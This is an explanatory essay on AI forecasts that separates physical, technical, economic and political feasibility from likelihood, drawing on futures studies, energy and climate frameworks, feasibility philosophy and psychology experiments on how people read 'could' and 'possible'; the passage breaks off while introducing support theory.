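# Separating physical feasibility from economic and political plausibility in AI forecasts

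## The different claims inside an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will do, or will be able to do, by some date. Governments make plans and investors commit money based on these forecasts. Forecasters make them by surveying experts, extending trends in computing power, running prediction markets or writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of one way the future could go. The best-known forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can.

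Many AI forecasts use the word "could", which can mean several things. For example, "AI could do all remote office work by 2030" may mean that physics allows this, that engineers could build the system in time, that someone would pay for it, that governments and the public would accept it, or that it will probably happen. Evidence for one of these claims can give almost no support to another. Researchers in futures studies, the academic field that examines possible futures, have sorted claims along similar lines for decades, for instance in the "futures cone", a diagram that nests probable futures inside plausible and possible ones.

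### One sentence, five claims

The weakest reading of a forecast is that the outcome is physically feasible, meaning that no law of nature and no hard limit on matter, energy or time rules it out. Laws of nature are not much of an obstacle to automating office work, since human brains are physical systems and already do it. The date is the harder part, because chips, power stations and data centres take years to build. Assessing a forecast for 2030 therefore requires an estimate of how much computing could exist by then and how much the work would need. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. That assumption matters a good deal if only expensive models can do the work.

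An outcome is technically feasible if people could build the thing by the stated date, given a serious effort. The evidence includes how well existing systems do on tests and how fast their scores rise. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a paying client would accept. Within eight months the top score had reached 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models look further along on ordinary office tasks, though the scores measure different things. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models met an average of 65% of the marking scheme,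 which gives partial credit, while the 15.8% counts only whole projects that a client could use. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the prospect of automating Epoch's jobs as "not yet".

Forecasters can't simply extrapolate these numbers to 2030. One popular method measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, in hours of human work, and extends the trend. This method fits freelance work badly, since the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

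A forecaster who says AI will do "all" work is making a claim about a lot of work on which hardly anyone has tested AI. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, the company's own count across 29 AI tests, finds that only 208 of 923 US occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Many of the 923 can't be done from home, but even among office and administrative occupations, only 21 of 51 meet that threshold.

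Economic viability means that someone would expect enough benefit to pay for building and using the system. The payer can be a firm, or a government that wants the system for defence or prestige. The relevant evidence is prices, wages and the cost of mistakes, and the freelance test allows a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the index's 240 projects represent more than $140,000 of professional work, or about $580 each. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, but failed attempts also cost money. If every attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each usable result would cost about $950. At $150 per attempt, the success rate would have to exceed about 26% for the AI to cost less than the professional, not counting the wages of whoever checks the work.

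This calculation is rough and probably makes the human look more competitive than they are. The cap is a maximum rather than an average, and a sensible client would give models only the kinds of project they do well. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. An estimate of economic viability in 2030 that uses 2026 prices is therefore likely to be too pessimistic, though nobody knows by how much.

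Political plausibility means that laws, governments and the public would allow the outcome, or would push for it. The evidence for it comes from statutes, licensing rules, court rulings, opinion polls, and what governments did in comparable cases. Benchmark scores are of little use here. For example, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported. The model worked and had customers throughout, but that did not prevent the restrictions.

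Likelihood is the probability that the outcome happens by the stated date. To ask about it, one has to replace "could do" with "will do" and decide what would count as the outcome. For example, one has to decide whether AI would have done "all" remote office work if people still did 2% of the hours. The other four claims all bear on likelihood, and so does evidence that belongs to none of them, such as how often similar forecasts have come true.

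### How the probabilities combine

Suppose a forecast concerns actual use, such as AI doing all remote office work by the end of 2030. If each of the four conditions (physical, technical, economic and political) is necessary for this outcome, its probability cannot exceed the probability of any one of them. A person who gives a 30% chance that governments will permit the change cannot consistently give a 40% chance that it will happen, however capable the models are.

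Getting from this ceiling to a number takes conditional probabilities, where a conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. With the vertical bar read as "given", the rule is:

P(outcome) = P(physical) × P(technical | physical) × P(economic | physical and technical) × P(political | physical, technical and economic)

The figures below are invented, to show how the rule works.

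| Condition | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Physically feasible | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Technically feasible | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Economically viable | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Politically plausible | 0.7 | 0.19 |

The probability of the outcome is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.189, or about 19%, even though each of the four factors is at least one half. Someone who holds these beliefs can say both that AI will more likely than not be *able* to do all remote office work by 2030 (54%) and that it very probably won't be doing so. A listener who takes the 54% as the chance of actual use overestimates that chance almost threefold.

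The rule gives the exact likelihood only if the four conditions are jointly sufficient as well as necessary, and they may not be. Firms could have an affordable, legal, working system and still not have reorganised around it by the deadline. The product would then need a fifth factor, the probability that the change happens given that all four conditions hold. If that probability is 0.8, the answer drops to 0.15. Each condition's probability must also assume that the earlier conditions are met. Multiplying four stand-alone probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent, and they may well not be, since a very cheap system would attract political support as well as buyers.

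### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast can have consistent arithmetic and still be inaccurate. One test of accuracy is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The usual summary measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen. Those seven contribute (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 each, the other three contribute (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 each, and the average is 0.21. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving 50% to every event. A rival who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and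 20% to the three that didn't would score 0.019, despite being slightly less well calibrated (the 90% forecasts all came true). The Brier score depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, as well as on calibration.

Confusing the layers also worsens a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. If 19 out of a hundred forecasts like the one in the table come true, a forecaster who gives each a 19% chance scores 0.154. A forecaster who gives each 54%, the chance that the technology will be ready, scores 0.276, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

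### RAND's three stages

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply a layered framework to AGI forecasts, judging three stages separately. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. The transformation of society begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

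These stages are events, while the five claims above are conditions and a probability, but the two schemes are compatible. Once a capability exists, it has been shown to be technically feasible. Deploying it also requires buyers and permission. Transformation is a stronger claim than the sentence about office work, because AI might do much of that work for years before economists could see the effect in national statistics.

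The framework resolves some disputes. Sarma and colleagues argue that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is dating the first stage and the economist the third. Changing the target can move a forecast by decades, as in the survey of AI researchers whose median dates for two versions of human-level automation were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming a long gap between stages, because software can spread almost instantly and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

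The researchers hold that definitions do not account for all disagreement, and that substantial disagreement remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data. This is plausible, but their study reviews other people's work and does not measure how much disagreement remains. Language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction.

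In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe forecasts of AI's economic effects as joint forecasts, which combine a view about capabilities with a view about how those capabilities spread. To separate the two, they wrote three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked economists and other groups for the probability of each scenario, economic forecasts under each, and overall forecasts. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% probability. Their median forecast for US growth in 2030 was still only 2.5% a year, rising to 3.3% if progress was rapid. Their reasons included slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

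Karger and colleagues then split up the variance in the growth forecasts. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3% of it, disagreement about growth given the same scenario accounted for 16.1%, and the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Fixing the level of capability therefore left nearly all of the disagreement in place. The true gap between the two kinds of disagreement may be somewhat smaller, because each scenario bundled skills as different as coding and robotics, and two economists could picture different AI capabilities in the same scenario.

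The study also shows how hard it is to keep the layers apart. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, but they counted a capability as achieved only if an AI could match humans on cost and reliability. Cost is a large part of economic viability, so the technical layer already included some economics. For 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question, the curves that the researchers fitted to the person's overall and rapid-progress forecasts were together inconsistent with the probability that person had given to rapid progress. The curve fitting may explain part of this, but people may also find it hard to state layered probabilities consistently.

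A layered forecast is easier to read and argue with than a bare "could", but it may not be more accurate. Nobody can settle this with AGI forecasts themselves because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI has not arrived, so there are no outcomes to score them against. Good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones either. The evidence has to come from forecasts and experiments whose results are known, and it has to show whether people who state the layers separately forecast more accurately than people who go straight to a single number.

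## Frameworks that sort futures by feasibility

Futures studies, energy research, climate science and political philosophy all have schemes for separating what is possible from what is likely. Most of these schemes start with a wide class of outcomes and narrow it, but they differ in what their users have to do, and few produce a probability that anyone could later check.

### The futures cone

The futures cone is a diagram with its tip at the present that widens towards the future. Norman Henchey proposed its four classes in the late 1970s: possible, plausible and probable futures, which are nested, and preferable futures. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew them as a cone in a health-care journal in 1994. Joseph Voros, then a foresight analyst at an Australian university, began adapting the diagram in 2000. In *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017), he defines the four classes roughly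 as follows.

| Class | Voros's test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | It might happen, given knowledge that people may gain one day | Even a faster-than-light "warp drive" |
| Plausible | It could happen, on the current understanding of physical laws and social processes | Physical, technical, economic and political conditions together |
| Probable | It is likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there | Likelihood, with no numerical threshold |
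| Preferable | It ought to happen | A value judgement, which can apply to a future in any other class |

Voros's "possible" is much wider than physical feasibility. In *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (2001), it includes even futures that break the currently accepted laws of physics. His "plausible" combines different kinds of constraints, and the cone has no separate place for cost or law. If one person thinks AI won't do all office work because it will cost too much, and another thinks governments will ban it, they would put the same mark on the diagram for unrelated reasons.

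The diagram is instead meant to widen a discussion. Voros added a class for "preposterous" futures, the ones people refuse to consider, and another for "potential" futures, which include those nobody has imagined. He suggests that a group start with futures projected from current trends and then move outwards to the preposterous ones. He also tried a class for the single future that someone predicts, but dropped it because it made people less open to alternatives.

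Charles Taylor's "Cone of Plausibility" requires more work. *Creating Strategic Visions* (Taylor, 1990) describes a course at the US Army War College in which each officer chose a current trend, researched it for several weeks and traced its consequences step by step to a point 15 years ahead. Classmates then criticised the analysis, including its use of history and its account of how trends affect one another. Taylor treated events such as a major war as "wild cards" outside the cone.

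Taylor held that projections 15 to 20 years ahead have no right or wrong answers, since nobody can predict that far except by chance. The class therefore picked the best essays by consensus. Taylor's view seems too pessimistic, because anyone could have checked a 1990 projection for 2005 once that year had passed, provided it named a specific enough outcome.

Van der Helm (2006) argues in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* that futurists often use the three words interchangeably and would understand the purpose of their work better if they distinguished them. The argument is about meaning and doesn't establish whether distinguishing the words improves forecasts.

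Other critics object to the diagram itself. *Addressing the Limitations of the Futures Cone* (Hejazi, 2025) argues that its neat classes make users think they have covered everything, that the picture is static, and that it leaves out people's power to change what happens. Voros answers some of this in his text, where he says that an idea's class changes over time and puts unimagined futures outside the cone. But people often copy a diagram without its text, so the worry about false completeness is reasonable. Hejazi's replacement, a network of linked futures with feedback loops, is so far untested.

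### Potentials in energy research and dimensions at the IPCC

Energy researchers do separate cost from physics. They estimate how much energy a resource could supply under tighter and tighter conditions:

- The theoretical potential is all the energy physically present, such as the sunlight that falls on a country.
- The technical potential is the part that equipment could capture, given its efficiency and the space available.
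- The economic potential is the part of this that would cost less than the alternatives.
- The market potential is the part that people would actually install, given policies, competition and habits.

In an invented example, 1,000 terawatt-hours of sunlight fall on a country's roofs each year. If panels fit on half of the roof area and convert 20% of the light, the technical potential is 100 terawatt-hours a year. Perhaps 40 of these would be cheaper than grid power, and owners would install enough panels to generate 15. Using the technical potential as a forecast would therefore overstate rooftop solar generation almost sevenfold.

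These figures are amounts of energy, not probabilities, but they separate categories that the cone combines. The same categories can also help interpret some AI estimates. Epoch AI's upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents is close to a technical potential, because it counts how many agents could run, not how many anyone would pay for.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, assesses measures such as wind power or carbon capture on six dimensions of feasibility: geophysical, environmental-ecological, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. It treats these dimensions as parallel rather than nested. For each one, the assessors look for published evidence of what would help or hinder the measure.

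The result is a profile that a government can use to identify which obstacle to work on. The profile is not a likelihood, and averaging the six judgements would not produce one, because excellent technology does not offset a ban.

### Feasible for whom?

Political philosophers became interested in feasibility because people often dismiss a proposal as infeasible without explaining what they mean. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith define a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. They propose a categorical test and a comparative one.

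Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (2019) restates and defends their account. The categorical test is whether some person or organised group could act at a given time to produce the outcome. Only hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, can make an outcome fail this test. The comparative test measures how likely the action is to succeed, given soft constraints as well, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation. People can in principle overcome soft constraints. The results of both tests can change over time. For example, a person who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today, but may be able to after studying it.

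The philosopher David Wiens objects that soft constraints depend on hard limits. Money, institutions and political will are finite, and using them for one goal leaves less for others, so two outcomes may each be feasible alone but not together. Silva replies that a fixed limit was always a hard constraint, and that its existence doesn't show that every obstacle is fixed. He also points out that resources depend on the agent. A US senator can help a health-care bill pass by voting for it, while volunteers would need a great deal of time and money to have the same effect.

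Silva would assess each outcome separately and consider combinations later. This is sensible for a single decision, but risky for a set of AI forecasts. If five companies each plan data centres that would use most of the available chips, each plan may be feasible on its own, but there would not be enough chips for all five.

Two features of the philosophers' account matter for forecasting. First, it requires an agent. If thousands of firms each decide separately to automate their offices, no organised group brought about the resulting economic change, so the account is of little use for judging how feasible that change was. Second, it treats comparative feasibility as a conditional probability, the chance of success if the agent acts. An outcome can therefore be highly feasible but very unlikely because nobody intends to act.

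### Possibilities without probabilities

All of this assumes that forecasters can find a decent probability when they want one. The philosopher Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, denies this for most predictions of the leading climate models. Climate scientists often run a collection of models and treat agreement among them as a rough guide to likelihood. A standard worry is that each team builds its model to be as good as possible, and nobody designs the collection to cover the full range of uncertainty. The models may agree because they share assumptions.

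Katzav's own argument is that a model's past successes support a probability for its new predictions only if scientists know what those successes imply about the model's doubtful assumptions. Scientists have to work this out mainly by using the model itself, so the reasoning is circular. Katzav concludes that probabilities from these models are typically unreliable, and that nobody can say by how much.

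Katzav illustrates this with the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only when given about ten times as much incoming fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused past collapses. Scientists could tell that this flaw was serious, but not how much it distorted the predictions. In such cases, Katzav thinks they should report what is possible, sometimes ranking the possibilities by how remote they are, without giving probabilities.

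"Possible" has to mean something stricter than "not ruled out by anything we know", because otherwise ignorance alone would make almost anything possible. Katzav requires a possibility to be consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are.

In Katzav's account, Corey Dethier objects that a model's simplifications alone are no reason to distrust it, so critics have to show what is wrong with each particular estimate. Dethier also thinks that a flawed model of uncertainty may still be the best one available, and that probabilities handle extreme outcomes better than bare possibilities do. Katzav replies that the complaint is that nobody can measure the effects of the models' known flaws, not that the models simplify. Katzav adds that a method that may mislead policymakers needs replacing even if it is the best available.

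Katzav's reply is convincing about the Atlantic circulation, where the flaw was large and its effect unknown, but it is harder to accept as a general policy. A government deciding how much to spend on flood defences has to weigh a remote possibility against its cost, and the weight it chooses works like a probability even if nobody writes it down. AGI forecasters have a similar problem to the climate modellers, because they know how AI systems score on benchmarks but not what those scores imply about untested work. Dethier's demand for case-by-case evidence at least suggests checking how good the probabilities in old forecasts were.

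The mathematical theory of possibility offers a compromise. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) applies it to the distant future. The theory gives each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. At least one outcome must have degree 1, and the degree of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees instead of their sum. Suppose a forecaster assigns 1 to slow AI progress, 1 to moderate progress and 0.6 to rapid progress. These are valid degrees of possibility, but they couldn't be probabilities because they add up to 2.6.

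On one common reading, each degree is an upper limit on the outcome's probability. The lower limit is 1 minus the highest degree among the alternatives, which here is 1 − 1 = 0. The forecaster is therefore saying that the probability of rapid progress is between 0 and 60%, which is an honest but not very informative way to express near-ignorance. Katzav rejects this reading because upper limits on probability bring back the difficulties that possibilities were meant to avoid.

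### Nordmann's "if and then" objection

Separating possibility from likelihood does little good if people forget the difference halfway through an argument. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused writers on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement of doing exactly this. One of his examples concerns research on ageing, and its steps are roughly these:

1. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder.
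2. It is scientifically possible to extend life indefinitely.
3. Immortality is therefore on its way, provided that researchers get support.
4. Anyone who questions whether the research can succeed in time is therefore complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the opening "if" as legitimate. The mistake is to treat the hypothetical future in the "if" as already on its way in the "then", usually without stating that step. Nordmann adds that promises about nanotechnology often rest on another unexamined step, from what the laws of nature allow to what people can build.

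The same move can go unnoticed when someone extrapolates a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through a computer. The rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring it close to natural speech by 2020. Nordmann did not dispute the measurements, but he complained that nobody had asked whether the trend would continue, or whether spelling by effort of concentration was even a step towards transmitting thoughts. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real before debating what to do about it.

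Nordmann argues that this matters even if the conditional is true, mainly because ethical attention is scarce and time spent on incredible futures is taken from technologies that are already changing people's lives.

Other ethicists have replied that an unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is, in expectation, as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. They also argue that ethicists who wait for a technology to become credible will have no guidance to give while scientists are still developing it. Both replies are good, but the first needs a probability for the "if", and Nordmann's complaint was that nobody had supplied one.

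Another difficulty is that judging a future "incredible" is itself a forecast, and one of Nordmann's looks weaker now that AI agents, by 2026, were completing some paid freelance projects. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could prove false. Nordmann said the prospect "remains incredible" and took Bostrom to be inferring equal probabilities from a lack of certainty. In the quoted passage, Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility.

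The objection still applies to much talk about AI, including layered forecasts. In the invented forecast of office work with an overall probability of 19%, the 70% chance of political acceptance assumed that the technology worked and paid for itself. A newspaper that reported "a 70% chance that governments will let AI take over office work" would be making the mistake Nordmann criticized, because it would leave out those conditions.

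### When one layer changes another

A future can move from one class to another, but several of these schemes treat each layer as fixed while the forecaster examines the next. Apollo is the standard counterexample. In Voros's primer, the Moon landing was possible but not yet plausible in 1961, because nobody knew how to do it. People learned how during the 1960s, and the landing became plausible, then probable, then a fact. It changed class because people worked to achieve a future that President Kennedy preferred.

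Technical feasibility already assumes a serious effort, so with hindsight the landing was technically feasible in 1961 as well. The two descriptions differ only in whether they assume that effort, so a forecaster has to state how much effort they assume.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government has a 30% chance of funding a large AI programme. The programme would have a 70% chance of reaching its goal by 2035, and without it the chance is 5%. The overall probability is:

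0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.245

The estimates of 70% and about 25% are both correct here because only the first assumes a serious effort. The multiplication rule allows the calculation to put the political decision before the technical result.

Policy also changes costs, which can break the nesting in energy studies. In the rooftop example, only 40 terawatt-hours of solar power were cheaper than the grid, but with a large enough subsidy, owners might install enough panels to generate 60. The market potential would then exceed the economic potential that is supposed to contain it, unless the researcher counted the subsidy when calculating the economic potential. An estimate of what AI will cost in 2030 likewise depends on assumptions about subsidies, taxes and export controls, even if the forecaster doesn't state them.

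"Plausible" can mean that a story is coherent or that it is fairly likely. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* traces the confusions between plausibility and probability through the history of both terms. A coherent scenario can still be unlikely. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, its probability is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

### Which schemes produce a number that anyone can score

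Most of these frameworks, including the futures cone, were not designed to produce forecasts that can be scored, so their lack of Brier scores is not a flaw. But testing whether layering improves calibration requires probabilities, and only some of the frameworks provide them.

| Scheme | What the user ends up with | How it could turn out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Futures cone | A class for each idea | Hard to say, unless the user gives "probable" a numerical range |
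| Cone of Plausibility | A scenario for a chosen year | A specific, dated claim in the scenario could fail |
| Nested energy potentials | Amounts of energy | Actual installation could differ from the market potential |
| IPCC dimensions | A profile of obstacles and aids | A measure could spread despite a supposedly serious barrier |
| Hard and soft constraints | A yes or no, and a chance of success if an agent acts | Agents who act could succeed more or less often than stated |
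| Katzav's possibilities | A list, sometimes ranked by remoteness | Something left off the list could happen |
| Possibility theory, read as upper limits | A range for each probability | Events could happen more often than the limits allow |
| Product of conditional probabilities | One probability for the outcome | A Brier score measures the error directly |

Forecasts of an agent's chance of success if it acts can be scored only on cases in which somebody tried, and people mostly try things that they expect to work. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated on those cases but very inaccurate about projects that nobody attempted.

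Japan's long-running technology surveys avoid some of these problems by asking experts separately when a technology will be realised technically and when it will be realised in society. Anyone can check the predicted dates once they have passed.

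## Experiments on how people read possibility as probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people distinguish possibility from likelihood. People often confuse the two, though how much depends a lot on the task.

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses "powerful AI", roughly an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei wrote, "I think it could come as early as 2026", and added that it might take much longer. The quoted sentence is typical of those that invite people to read possibility as probability. It gives no probability, so readers have to supply their own. The experiments mostly concerned batteries, sea levels and elections rather than AI, but many used sentences of the same form.

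### "Can" and the top of the range

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how a product had performed in tests and asked them to write natural sentences about it. When laptop batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They also used "can" this way for unwelcome outcomes. Speakers therefore use "can" for results that are rare because they are extreme, but in a further experiment, people took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, repeated the finding with climate projections, in English and Norwegian, and with "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can".

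A speaker can call a 5% outcome possible and leave a listener believing the odds are roughly even, without either of them misusing the word. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), 50 online participants saw charts in which only about 5% of cases reached the top value. Depending on the product, 73% to 77% of them completed "It is possible that…" with that top value. Another 43 participants, Norwegian students who saw no chart, were told that a battery would "possibly" last three hours. On average, they thought the speaker had a probability of 53% in mind.

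Making the top value more common changed little. Among 59 other students, 89% chose it for "possible" when it was the rarest result, and 78% when it was the most common. "Possible" seems to mark a limit. A battery that lasts 3.5 hours has already lasted 1.5, so there is little point in saying it can last 1.5. When participants could add a modifier, about 70% added "up to". Listeners hear the word and the number but can't tell that the number comes from the edge of the speaker's range.

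In Amodei's sentence, "as early as" means the same as "up to". The sentence is consistent with 2026 being either the earliest date Amodei took seriously or a date he thought was as likely as not. A reader who takes "could" to mean about 50% would be right in the second case, but in the first would greatly overestimate the chance Amodei had in mind.

### The same people as speaker and listener

In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota had the same people do both tasks. American participants saw a chart of projected sea-level rises by 2100, completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise … inches", and then estimated the chance of the rise they had written down. The table shows the averages for "unlikely" (93 participants) and "possible" (98).

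| Wording of the sentence | Projections with exactly that rise | Projections with that rise or more | Chance participants gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 5% | 21% | 25% |
| 10% to 33% | 23% | 76% | 54% |
| Unlikely (10% to 33%) | 14% | 45% | 29% |
| Possible | 25% | 50% | 58% |
| 33% to 66% | 32% | 63% | 54% |
| Possible (33% to 66%) | 37% | 71% | 55% |

People who wrote that a rise was "possible" gave it a 58% chance, although only 25% of the projections showed it. When the word came with a percentage range, people chose more common values, and the gap fell from about 33 points to 18. But people who had just completed a sentence giving a rise a probability of 10% to 33% still put its chance at 54%.

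However, if "will rise 14 inches" means 14 inches or more (the "or more" column), the average estimates for the two purely verbal sentences are about right. Many individual estimates probably weren't, since only 26% of participants in the "unlikely" experiment gave estimates closer to the "or more" figure than to the exact one.

The preference for extremes also depends on whether people choose the word themselves. In the first experiment in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), British participants chose both the word and the value. Most named the most common value and described it with words like "likely" or "expected", and only 15% of the statements named an extreme. But participants still gave their chosen value a 64% chance, when only about 30% of the products had shown exactly that value. So the extremity effect is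 specific to particular words, such as "possible" and "can", while overestimating a named outcome is more general.

A later experiment in that series, with 225 participants, points to a partial remedy. When people estimated how many of the tested products fell within the range they had named, their answers tracked the true figures closely (a correlation of about 0.86). Their estimates of the range's probability tracked them much less well (about 0.45). Forecasters might do better by thinking in counts, although it is hard to say what they would count for an event like the arrival of powerful AI.

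Vague wording can also earn forecasters credit that they would not get from a score. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture by Teigen (2025), described two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and the other said this was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group learned that oil did reach $20, and two thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. Whoever had given the higher probability would have the better Brier score. Someone who says "could" in a forecast about AI may similarly get credit if the event happens, and can't be shown wrong if it doesn't.

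### Imagining and explaining an outcome

After the sentence about 2026, Amodei sets timing aside, assumes that powerful AI will come reasonably soon, and describes the medical and economic progress that might follow. Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. Carroll (1978) attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if it comes to mind easily.

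Derek Koehler, who reviewed such studies in 1991, proposed another mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, people have to treat it as true for a while. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that fits it, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. When they later judge whether the outcome will happen, they don't fully undo this. Nordmann complained of much the same slide from "if" to "then" in writing about nanotechnology. Philip Tetlock found that political experts gave inflated probabilities after working through scenarios.

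Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. The disease seemed more likely to students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, and less likely to those who imagined symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Powerful AI may also be hard to picture, which may lead some readers to underestimate its likelihood.

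Hirt and Markman showed in 1995 that explaining how things could turn out differently reduces the effect. Amodei's remark that powerful AI might take much longer gives readers an alternative, but his essay describes that future in far less detail.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) ran one of the few experiments on a real technology. They asked some householders in Arizona to imagine using cable television and told others about its benefits. About 47% of those who imagined using it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. Imagining cable television made people more likely to subscribe, so a higher forecast for that group would have been correct.

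### Adding details to a story

Suppose Amodei had written that a government could pay for enormous data centres, leading to powerful AI in 2026. This scenario is less probable than powerful AI arriving in 2026 by any route, but it may sound more convincing because it includes a cause.

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two events together more likely than one of them alone, and gave it that name. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller *and* a feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits, or how coherent a story is, and report this as a probability.

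They found the same pattern among 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

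Both estimates were low, and no forecaster saw both questions. Mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to crisis that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the error was that the first group's estimate for the suspension alone was too low. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which of them was badly calibrated.

The wording of the question also affects how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. In a question about a health survey, Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% of people committed it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics argue that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", so their answers need not be mistakes. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) ran joint experiments to settle the dispute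 and still found the effect with some questions about frequencies. Even if the critics are right, forecasting has a problem, because people asked for probabilities may give judgements of plausibility instead.

Agreement between sources can have a similar effect. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) describes people who heard two advisers each call an event "rather likely" and concluded that it was "quite likely". This inference is reasonable if the advisers have separate evidence, but much less so if two AI forecasters are extending the same trend in computing power.

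### Listing the ways an event could happen

A conjunction adds conditions, whereas a list of alternatives ("by this route, or that one, or some other") leaves the event unchanged. Such a list can still raise its judged probability. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, explains this by holding that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly how strongly the evidence that comes to mind favours it. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

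P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

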